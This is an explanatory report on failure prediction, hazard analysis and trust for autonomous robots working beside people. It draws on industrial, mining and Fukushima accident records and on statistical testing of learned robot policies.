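# Failure prediction and trust in autonomous robots operating alongside humans

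## What failure, safety and trust mean when people work beside robots

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings, choose their own movements and carry them out without a person steering them. They now work near people in factories, mines, nuclear sites and disaster zones, and they sometimes fail. Failure prediction means identifying a failure before it happens, either by testing the robot before it starts work or by monitoring it for signs of trouble while it works. Trust matters because a warning doesn't protect people who ignore it, and how people respond depends on what they believe about the robot.

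The robotics vocabulary of ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy means the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), keeps that wording and does not count a teleoperated manipulator, an arm that a person drives from a distance, as a robot. A single machine may drive itself down a corridor and then wait for an operator to steer its arm, so asking which parts of a job a robot does alone is more useful than asking whether it is autonomous. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, cites a ten-level scale that ends with a machine able to operate unsupervised.

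### From written programs to trained policies

Most robots at work today rank low on any such scale. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) estimates that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose units for repetitive work such as spray-painting cars. According to *Integrating Risk in Humanoid Robot Control for Applications in the Nuclear Industry* (2018), an operator programs the arm's path in advance or a computer drawing of the part supplies it, and the controller only has to follow that path precisely. This works as long as the surroundings match the program, but a pipe that hangs ten centimetres lower than the drawing shows is enough to make the robot fail. Remote control is a poor substitute in a nuclear cell, where, according to *Autonomous Robots in Hazardous Environments*, an essay from the University of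 Liverpool, radiation shielding restricts the operator's view.

Engineers have usually built more flexible robots from separate programs: one finds the pipe in the camera image, another plans a route for the arm, and a third drives the motors. When such a robot goes wrong, they can ask which program was at fault. A trained policy replaces many of these programs with one, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Nobody writes the policy's rules by hand. Typically, people steer the robot through a task many times, and engineers then adjust the network until its output resembles what those people did. RT-1, an early example, learned from about 130,000 episodes recorded on 13 robots of a single type (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*).

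A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements for many different tasks. Its developers begin with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot data. RT-2 was the first, and most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as

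π(Aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ stands for what the robot has to go on at moment t (images, the instruction, the state of its own joints) and Aₜ is a chunk, a run of future movements that the network outputs together. The symbol π gives the probability of each possible chunk under those observations. Because the movements come in chunks, the robot may carry out several of them before the network takes in a new image, and so go on reaching for a pipe that has shifted. The formula also has no separate term for "where the pipe is" that an engineer could check, although some VLAs do output a readable subtask before they act.

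In exchange, a VLA can handle objects and instructions that no programmer listed, but nobody can directly determine the limits of what it can do. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Why hazardous places raise the stakes

People send robots into dangerous rooms to avoid going in themselves, but people are usually in there too. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes a field exercise in which an operator drove a robot into a mock-up of a contaminated room in a nuclear plant and used its arm to remove a contaminated object. A team member who stood in the area as a safety spotter had to guide the operator to get the robot out. In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) point out that autonomous robots in such places are often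 safety-critical, meaning their failure can injure or kill someone. A worker may be relying on the robot to hold a load steady, or to report whether radiation is low enough to enter.

Ordinary mistakes also have worse consequences there. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) discusses robots that cut up and sort radioactive waste inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets into which workers traditionally reach through thick gloves. Often nobody knows exactly what a waste canister holds until someone opens it. A clumsy grip on a sharp object would only scratch most robot arms, but in a glovebox it can pierce the robot's protective sleeve or breach the containment. A ruined robot adds to the radioactive waste. A robot that stops may block the way, or someone may have to fetch it. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015), which draws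 on experience at the physics laboratory CERN, warns that rescuers may end up abandoning a failed robot on the site.

A hypothetical example makes these problems easier to calculate. A tracked robot with one arm cuts and sorts old pipework in a contaminated room, and two workers enter to change its tools. Each job consists of cutting one length of pipe and placing it in the right container. The robot fails on 5% of jobs, or about 10 in every 200.

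Whether a 5% failure rate is high depends partly on what happens after a failure. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin use the same figure to argue for recovery. If 5% of attempts fail and 5% of recoveries also fail, only 0.25% of tasks end in failure (0.05 × 0.05). This assumes that the second attempt fails independently of the first, but the causes they list for a bad grip include poor lighting and a blocked camera, which would probably still be present at the second attempt.

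### Reliability, safety, trustworthiness and trust

The 5% describes reliability, meaning how often the robot works. That figure depends on whether mistakes are counted per movement or per job. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If a job took fifty movements, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, only about 60% of jobs would be completed without a mistake.

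Safety concerns whether anyone is hurt, not whether the job succeeds. A pipe dropped in the wrong container and a pipe dropped on a worker's foot each count as one failed job, but only the second injures someone. Harm can also occur without a failed job. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which every component worked as specified. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. Just after catalyst was added to the reactor, as the computer was beginning to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls while the water flow was still low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

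Learned robot policies show the same gap between reliability and safety. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 policies on simulated tabletop tasks and checked each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force or 5 millimetres of movement in a neighbouring object. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of rollouts, but each broke at least one limit in 18–28% of rollouts. These figures are not injury rates, because the simulated scenes contain no people and moving a nearby cup by six millimetres counts as a violation. The comparison between models is more informative. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits less often, on 72.0% of rollouts against 77.4%.

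Trustworthiness is the property of a robot that justifies relying on it for a given task in a given place. A robot can be safe without being trustworthy. *HazardArena* (2026) reports a test of a vision-language-action (VLA) model on a real arm with five families of tasks, each pairing safe instructions with a hazardous one, such as mixing the wrong cleaning products. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Adding refusals to the training cut hazardous completions to 0.4% and left safe ones at 47.4%. The second version was safe in this narrow sense, but it still failed at more than half of its ordinary tasks, too many for people to rely on it at work.

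Trust is a state of the person. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (2021) points out that people may distrust a robot that meets technical standards of reliability, and may trust one that does not. If engineers repaired the invented robot and had solid evidence that it was now fit to work beside, it would be trustworthy. But a worker who had once watched it drop a pipe might still distrust it and refuse to go near it.

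People can also easily trust a robot too much. A worker who has watched thirty jobs in a row go well may feel safe turning her back on the arm, but a robot that fails on 5% of jobs will complete thirty in a row about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, if the jobs are independent). In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) treat such overtrust as a safety risk and want trust to match the robot's skills, which researchers call calibrated trust. Trust has to be calibrated for each task, since the same worker may sensibly trust the robot to sort pipe but not to hold one above her head.

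Engineers often do not distinguish between failure, safety and trust. Mehdi Hosseinzadeh, a roboticist interviewed in Washington State Magazine's *AI and robotics* (2026), calls his concern "technical trust", which he explains as making robots reliable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", which is closer to conduct than to feeling. For example, a worker whose supervisor sends her into a room with a robot depends on it, whatever she thinks of it.

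### Faults, failures and alarms

Avižienis and colleagues also define the usual terms fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a cracked wire to the camera on the invented robot's wrist, and it can lie dormant for weeks. An error is a wrong state inside the system. When the arm bends far enough, the cracked wire produces an error, and the computed position of the pipe is now four centimetres off. A failure occurs when the robot does not do what the task, or the safety of people, requires. Many errors never cause a failure, but if nothing corrects this one, the blade comes down in the wrong place.

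They also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described the job badly. This clause matters a lot for trained policies. A policy often comes with little more than an instruction and a test for success, so somebody has to write down what the robot must not do before anyone can count its failures.

A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a half-cut pipe hanging over the spot where the workers stand. It does not require a fault, since an arm that swings as intended is still a hazard once somebody steps within reach.

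A monitor is a program that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Salfner (2012), in *Proactive Fault Management*, a lecture on computer systems, describes its output as either a yes-or-no decision or a score for how failure-prone the situation is. An alarm on an attempt that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failure that raised no alarm is a miss. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives a small real case, in which a robot made 19 attempts at a task on a stove:

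| | Attempt failed | Attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 1 (false alarm) |
| No alarm | 3 (misses) | 7 |

With so few attempts, a single further false alarm would have doubled the rate.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. On the stove task, the alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That interval can overstate lead time, because an operator may stop a robot only after seeing it go wrong, when the failure may already be several seconds old. Detection recognises a failure that has begun, while prediction warns before it happens. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor for detection and explicitly excludes prediction from its aims. *ActProbe* (2026) reports earlier alarms, before a failure becomes visually recognisable, though a failure can begin before anyone watching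 could recognise it. Two seconds of real lead time would be enough for the two workers in the pipe room to step back from the arm, but far too little for them to leave the room.

Whoever decides whether those workers may go in should first list the ways the robot can fail and identify which of them could hurt someone. They should then estimate how often each failure will happen, based on tests of the policy and the wear on motors and batteries. Since no estimate will be zero, the robot needs a monitor, and every alarm needs a planned response. The reactor accident suggests that this response should not always be to freeze. Some failures will raise no alarm, so the design of the robot and the room has to limit the harm they can do. The decision-maker should also consider what the workers believe about the robot, how they behave around it, and whether its record supports those beliefs and that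 behaviour. All of this goes into the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

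## How robots have failed in hazardous places, and how to list the failures that matter

Robot accidents have happened in factories, mines, disaster sites and the wrecked nuclear plant at Fukushima Daiichi. A robot can harm people in two ways. It can strike or crush someone while doing its job, or it can stop, jam or get stuck and endanger whoever has to go in and deal with it.

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. The automated inventory system was giving trouble, so Robert Williams, aged 25, went to fetch parts by hand. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes how he climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot carried on working, and nobody found him for half an hour. The trouble with the inventory system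 had put him in the path of a robot that had not broken down.

### Deaths and injuries in factories

Later deaths often followed the same course. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots from the national census of workplace deaths. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact. At least 24 people died during maintenance on the robot. Of the 17 maintenance cases with a recorded task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault, so even a minor failure can become dangerous when someone reaches in to fix it.

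The share of deaths with maintenance in their description rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. Part of that rise may come from more detailed descriptions, because the census allowed much longer ones from 2011.

Injuries in South Korea show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Robots crushed or trapped the worker in 52% of them and collided with the worker in 36%. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents. Another 46% happened during operation, but typically during an abnormal task, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

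The largest set of robot injury claims includes many accidents that have little to do with a moving arm. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. In about a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power. Another fifth (the two groups may overlap) came from overexertion, for example while lifting robot parts. Falls, slips and trips made up only 10.6% of claims but 29.5% of the cost. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped. That is plausible, but they did not count hours worked near robots, so we cannot calculate the risk per hour from their figures.

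All these counts are probably too low. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, notes that injury records have no standard code for robots. Both American studies therefore had to search free-text descriptions for words such as "robot". Both also mostly cover robots bolted to the floor. Mobile robots account for 7 of Layne's 41 deaths and 6% of the Ohio claims, and the data end before humanoid robots reached factories in significant numbers.

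### Driverless trucks in mines

Mines provide a better record of large robots that move among people. About 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, read the summaries of incidents that Western Australian mines reported between January 2010 and May 2021, and found 53 that involved such trucks.

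The largest group, 18 incidents, began when a vehicle with a driver entered the path the control system had reserved for a truck. Seven of those ended in a collision. Ten more incidents were losses of traction on wet roads, and another ten came from mechanical or electrical faults.

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes one such encounter, a collision in 2014. A control room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way in the dark, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

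Driverless trucks still appear to be safer overall than the trucks they replaced. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite figures from the mining company Rio Tinto of 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites, against 2.76 at manual ones. At the Jimblebar mine, where the 2014 collision happened, incidents of all kinds fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the owner introduced autonomous trucks. Both comparisons come from the companies, and Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia while its manual sites are more widely spread, but geography alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Automation removes the driver, who is the person most exposed to a crash, and the remaining risk falls on people in other vehicles and on foot.

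### When someone has to go in after the robot

People on foot usually approach a driverless truck because it has stopped. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine failed, and two trucks stopped. Two operators went to drive them away by hand. According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), the trucks still had contact, but the control system was holding them outside a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost it.

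Staff elsewhere, believing that none of the trucks could restart, began to deactivate the silent vehicles. When they deactivated the last one, its protective zone disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous command. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way.

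Robots often fail in the field. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) covers 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots in search-and-rescue and military work. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counts as a failure. If failures arrive at a steady rate, a two-hour mission would have a 72% to 90% chance of finishing without one. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on 10 studies and 15 robot models, including those that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center.

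Carlson found that physical failures most often occurred in the control system and the effectors, which are moving parts such as tracks and grippers. In two of Carlson's sources, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another, 94% of failures halted the task until someone made the repair. The machines are over twenty years old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But repairing a robot on the spot still exposes a person to the hazards the robot was meant to keep people away from.

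Radiation can prevent people from retrieving a failed robot. Kawatsuma, in *Nuclearized Robotics*, a review by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, counts more than 20 robots in the emergency response at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, two of which never came back. One of them, Quince, was surveying the Unit 2 reactor building on 20 October when its communication cable failed on the way down from the top floor. It stayed on the third floor, where it had measured 40 millisieverts an hour, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A common limit for radiation workers is an average of 20 millisieverts a year, which a person beside Quince would have reached in half an hour. The robots that did return were contaminated and exposed their operators to radiation.

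TEPCO, the plant's owner, lost more robots when it began sending them into the containment vessels around the reactors. CIO, a trade magazine, lists a snake-like robot lost in 2015 and several failures in 2017. One robot got stuck and TEPCO abandoned it with its cable cut, another got trapped in a ditch in the grating, and radiation ruined the camera of a third. Asama (2024), a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, groups the direct causes of these losses into communication failures, operating mistakes and radiation damage. He adds that the robots were prototypes and that nobody knew the surroundings well.

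Such problems have persisted despite careful preparation. TEPCO planned to collect its first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2 on 22 August 2024, but workers noticed that the five pipes that push the robot inward were in the wrong order. The next attempt came nearly three weeks later, according to the news outlet Cheddar. Cameras then malfunctioned during the same trial, and the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Archive holds a record of the investigation.

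The operation has so far removed about 0.9 grams of debris, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). An estimated 880 tonnes remain in three reactors, and World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed* reports that full-scale removal will start in 2037 at the earliest.

On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began inserting a much larger arm into Unit 2 to cut away obstacles and map the inside over about half a year. IRID (2026), the Japanese institute for nuclear decommissioning research, had worked on the technology since 2017. The arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO also want AI-controlled robots for the site. The candidates include an arm that cuts and removes pipes.

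### What a cause label leaves out

Engineers commonly sort failures into hardware, software, perception, planning, interaction and human error. These categories help a team consider more than one kind of cause, but assigning a failure to one of them can also lead the team to stop investigating too early.

Radiation ruined the robot's camera at Fukushima. This counts as a hardware failure, and the obvious remedy is a more radiation-resistant camera. Being able to drive the robot out without a camera would also have saved it, but a team that treats the case as a hardware problem is unlikely to consider that.

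A "software" failure can mean that the program departed from its specification or that the specification was wrong. In 2019 an autonomous truck at the Christmas Creek mine stopped when its communications dropped. According to press reports quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, when the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it but reversed into it anyway. The company's chief executive said this was not a failure of the autonomous system. He may have been right in the narrow sense that the program did what its designers had asked for. Testing a program against its specification would never reveal an error in the specification itself.

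Perception failures often involve information that a person used to supply. The trucks at Jimblebar could not detect that a road was wet or distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Several slid out of their lanes because their sensors suddenly picked up objects. Human drivers had noticed the rain, slowed down and warned one another. A better object detector would help with the tumbleweed, but a person would still have to supply the information about rain.

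In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong movements. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into an excavator and kept ramming it for about 14 seconds as it tried to reach its programmed coordinates. The excavator's driver was unhurt. The dozer's route would have been fine if the excavator had not been there. No collision avoidance system was running, and the supervisor was busy with a fault on another dozer. The label "planning failure" leaves out these circumstances, and it is even less informative for a trained policy, which has no separate planner.

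Responsibility for an interaction failure, such as the collision with the water cart, can go unassigned because everyone involved contributed to it. WorkSafe WA, however, traced that collision partly to how the mine approved changes to roads in its control system.

Human error is the easiest label to overuse. Carlson divides it into slips, where someone means to do the right thing but does it wrongly, and mistakes, where the intention is wrong. Slips were more common. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents they studied directly to unsafe behaviour. But a worker may clear a jam without stopping the robot because a proper stop and restart takes ten minutes and the jam comes back every hour. Someone who records only the unsafe behaviour will order more training without fixing the cause of the jam.

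### Listing failures function by function

The team first needs to settle the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, people and loads for which it is judging the robot. Without them, the list of possible failures is endless.

Suppose the team limits the invented robot that cuts and sorts pipework to steel pipes of up to 15 kilograms in a single room with fixed lighting. A supervisor outside watches through cameras over a radio link. The two workers enter only to change the tools, while the arm is empty and still. If the link drops, the robot stops, and it resumes where it left off when the link returns.

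The team then lists what the robot has to do: drive to the pipe, find it, grip it, cut it, carry it to the right container and let go. It must also keep in contact with the supervisor and stay clear of people. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes each of these functions and asks how it could fail, why, and what would follow. A function can fail because it doesn't happen at all, happens only partly, happens at the wrong moment, or happens when nobody wanted it. Four of the resulting entries might look like this:

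| Failure | Possible causes | What follows | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped pipe | Worn gripper pads; the policy opens the gripper too early; a pipe heavier than expected | The pipe falls and may roll, spreading contamination | Anyone below or beside the arm |
| Frozen arm | Overheated motor; crashed controller; jammed blade | The job stops, perhaps with a half-cut pipe overhead | Whoever goes in to free it |
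| Lost radio link | Thick walls; interference; damaged antenna | The robot stops; the supervisor loses the picture and the remote stop button | Whoever goes in to find out why |
| Worker not seen | Dirty lens; a worker partly behind a pipe; a protective suit unlike those in the training data | The arm carries on moving | The worker |

The last column separates failures that injure someone directly from those that draw people into the room. A frozen arm in a contaminated room belongs to the second group, because the rescuers are exposed to radiation and may have to work under a hanging pipe. Someone who considered only the arm's movements would probably dismiss this failure as lost production.

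Traditional FMEA analyzes a machine part by part, which suits motors and antennas but not a trained policy. The policy is one part, and its failure mode is "outputs the wrong movement", which covers almost everything that could go wrong. Analyzing the robot by function instead at least gives separate entries for gripping, cutting and letting go, each of which somebody can test.

### Hazards with nothing broken

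Each FMEA entry starts from something that fails. The entry for the lost radio link ends with a stopped robot, which looks safe, so the analyst moves on. The analyst writes no entry for the link coming back, because that is not a failure.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, works back from the harm through the people and machines that control the robot. The analyst first identifies the outcomes to prevent, such as an injury or an excessive dose of radiation, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard in the pipe room is the arm moving while a worker is within its reach.

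The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what can give commands, and what information each of them has. The supervisor can start and stop the robot, but sees the room only through the cameras. The workers can see the arm but may not know which mode it is in. The diagram should also include the robot's program, because it controls when the robot stops or carries on.

The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

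- Nobody gives it when the situation needs it.
- Somebody or something gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

"Resume work" is dangerous whenever a worker is within reach of the robot, so the analyst looks for ways the robot could resume at such a moment. The supervisor might press the button too early, or the robot might restart without anyone pressing it. Suppose interference cuts the link in the middle of a cut, the robot stops, and the two workers go in to see what is wrong. When the interference passes and the link returns, the robot resumes cutting while one of them is leaning over the blade.

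In this sequence the radio has recovered, the motors work and the program follows its rule exactly. The danger comes from the workers' belief that a stopped robot will stay stopped. Two operators at the Western Australian mine believed the same about their trucks. The trucks were in "exception" mode, from which a truck can drive off by itself, rather than "suspended". Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them.

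STPA turns a finding like this into a requirement that whoever designs the restart can use. Here, the requirement might be that after any stop, the arm stays still until both workers have confirmed that they are out of its reach.

An experienced engineer might have spotted this hazard during an FMEA by asking what happens when the link comes back. STPA makes finding it less a matter of luck, but the diagram takes time to draw, the questions multiply quickly, and the analysis doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a comparison of four methods, including FMEA and STPA, applied to mining automation. Each method found dangerous interactions between people and machines, and each had weaknesses. The comparison favoured combining methods, which seems right for the pipe room too, because FMEA would find the worn gripper pad faster and STPA would be more likely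 to find the restart.

Either method depends on who takes part in the analysis. Lee and colleagues looked at three risk assessments of robots in Korean electronics firms, which listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards. Most of the hazards were mechanical, and none of the assessments considered the operators' characteristics or state of mind, although they judged that personal factors played a part in two-thirds of the accidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend going through each task with a range of operators and others whom the system affects. The people who change the tools know, for example, that a blade jams and how workers actually clear it.

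### Ranking the list

In FMEA, analysts traditionally rank failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. This can give a less severe failure priority over one that could kill someone. For example, a robot failing to see a worker might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a robot putting a pipe in the wrong container might score 4 × 6 × 3 = 72.

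Safety engineers often use a risk graph instead. The version in ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety controls of machinery, requires three judgements: whether an injury would be slight (normally healing) or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or frequently, and whether they would have a realistic chance of avoiding the danger once it appears or hardly any. Together, these determine how reliable the protection against that hazard must be, on a scale from a to e. Level e, the strictest, allows fewer than one dangerous failure of the protection per ten million hours.

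For the pipe room, the team might reach these results:

| Hazard | Injury | Exposure | Chance of avoiding it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves because it has not seen a worker | Serious | Frequent: every tool change | Hardly any | e |
| The arm restarts when the radio link returns | Serious | Rare: only after a lost link | Hardly any | d |
| A pipe falls from the gripper | Serious | Rare: the arm should be empty when workers enter | Hardly any | d |
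| A half-cut pipe hangs over a frozen arm | Serious | Rare: only after a freeze | Realistic: the workers can see it and prop it up | c |

The chance of avoiding harm depends heavily on how much warning people get and how fast the hazard moves. A pipe that falls one metre lands in less than half a second, too fast for most people to move a foot. At the mine, horns warned the two operators and the heavy machine moved slowly, and both escaped. If the arm gave a clear warning and waited a few seconds before every restart, the second hazard in the table would drop from d to c.

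Exposure is easy to underestimate because a plan for normal work leaves out the visits that failures cause. If half of the invented robot's 10 failures in 200 jobs require someone to enter the room, that adds five entries, each just after a failure, when the arm may still be holding something. If these entries happen often enough, exposure to the dropped pipe can no longer be rated "rare", and the dropped pipe moves up to level e.

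The ranking holds only for the operating conditions the team fixed at the start. The collision with the water cart followed the release of a new loop in a control system, when nothing on the ground matched it. In the pipe room, a heavier pipe, a third worker or a new tool would be a reason to review the list again. A retrained policy would also be a reason, even on unchanged hardware, because it may grip, reach and pause differently from the one the team analysed.

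## Estimating how often the robot will fail before it is deployed

A real team would have to estimate its pipe-cutting robot's failure rate by running trials and counting failures. Suppose the robot fails on 3 of 60 trial jobs. The best single estimate is 5%, but robots with quite different failure rates could have produced the same count, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. A robot that failed on 14% of jobs would have three or fewer failures in 60 only about 2.5% of the time, and a robot that failed on 1% would have three or more about as rarely. Over the next 200 jobs, the team could plausibly see anywhere from 2 to 28 failures.

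*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually run only 20 to 30 rollouts on hardware, so a few lucky successes can reverse the ranking of two policies. Trials on real robots are also slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the OpenVLA model in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work, even though they were short tabletop tasks.

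### What a run of successes proves

If a robot fails on a share p of jobs, and each job is independent of the others, its chance of completing n jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below some limit p₀ with 95% confidence, the team needs enough successes that a robot at the limit would rarely manage them:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀), or roughly 3/p₀

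For a limit of 5%, that means 59 successes in a row. One failure along the way raises the number considerably:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

"95% confidence" means that a robot that fails on 5% of jobs or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a robot that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how good such robots usually are. Even a robot that fails on only 2% of jobs would complete 59 in a row only about 30% of the time, so a robot needs to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

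The formula assumes that the trials resemble the work the robot will do and don't repeat one another. Sixty cuts through the same pipe in the same position provide evidence closer to that of one trial than of sixty.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates of harm

A few thousand trials may be feasible for estimating how often the robot drops a pipe, but they are far too few for the hazard at the top of the team's list, the arm moving because the robot has not detected a worker. For that hazard, level e allows fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. By the same arithmetic, a single robot would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this limit. A thousand robots could do it in about three and a half years, provided that nobody changed the software during that time.

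*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were somewhat safer than human drivers would take far longer, because detecting a small difference requires more data.

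Xingyu Zhao and colleagues replied in 2019, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, that this calculation ignores everything engineers know before the first mile. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines that prior knowledge with the tests. In the simplest version, the engineers state a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is below a more modest limit p is at least

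θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The method is conservative because it places all the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above p, where successful trials reduce it least.

Suppose the team is 90% sure, before any testing, that its robot fails on no more than 1 job in 10,000. It then needs 830 successful jobs in a row to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 if it used no prior knowledge. If the team starts only 50% sure, it needs 3,270, so weak prior knowledge doesn't reduce the testing required. However many jobs succeed, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 never rises above the initial 90%.

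The Bayesian reply therefore depends on justifying the prior. A prior of 90% may be easy to defend for a motor brake with decades of service records, but it is hard to see what evidence would support that figure for a trained policy, whose rules nobody wrote or can read. So Kalra and Paddock are right about the policy, and the Bayesian reply is most useful for the simple protective devices around it.

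### Comparing two policies

Teams often ask an easier question, such as whether a retrained policy is better than the old one, but they can still easily mislead themselves by checking the results as they arrive. Suppose a team plans 59 trials, sees one failure, runs 34 more without another, and then cites the table's figure of 93 trials for one failure. A robot with a 5% failure rate would pass either test alone less than 5% of the time, but it would pass 7.5% of the time if the team accepted a pass on either one.

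A sequential test accounts for this repeated checking from the start. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The testers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of declaring the wrong winner, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk over the planned trials and calculates whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts.

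On a two-armed robot that folded towels, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have shown that the later version was better after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. The models Octo-Base and OpenVLA had much closer success rates at putting a carrot on a plate, 68% and 76%. After 100 trials of each, the test still could not show which model was better, though many robotics papers would have reported the eight-point difference as an improvement.

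The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of policies. Six policies make 15 pairs, and dividing a 5% risk of error equally among them leaves a third of a percent for each. *AnyRank* moves the allowed risk from settled pairs to undecided ones and selects which policy to run next. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to partial scores, such as credit for gripping an object but missing the container.

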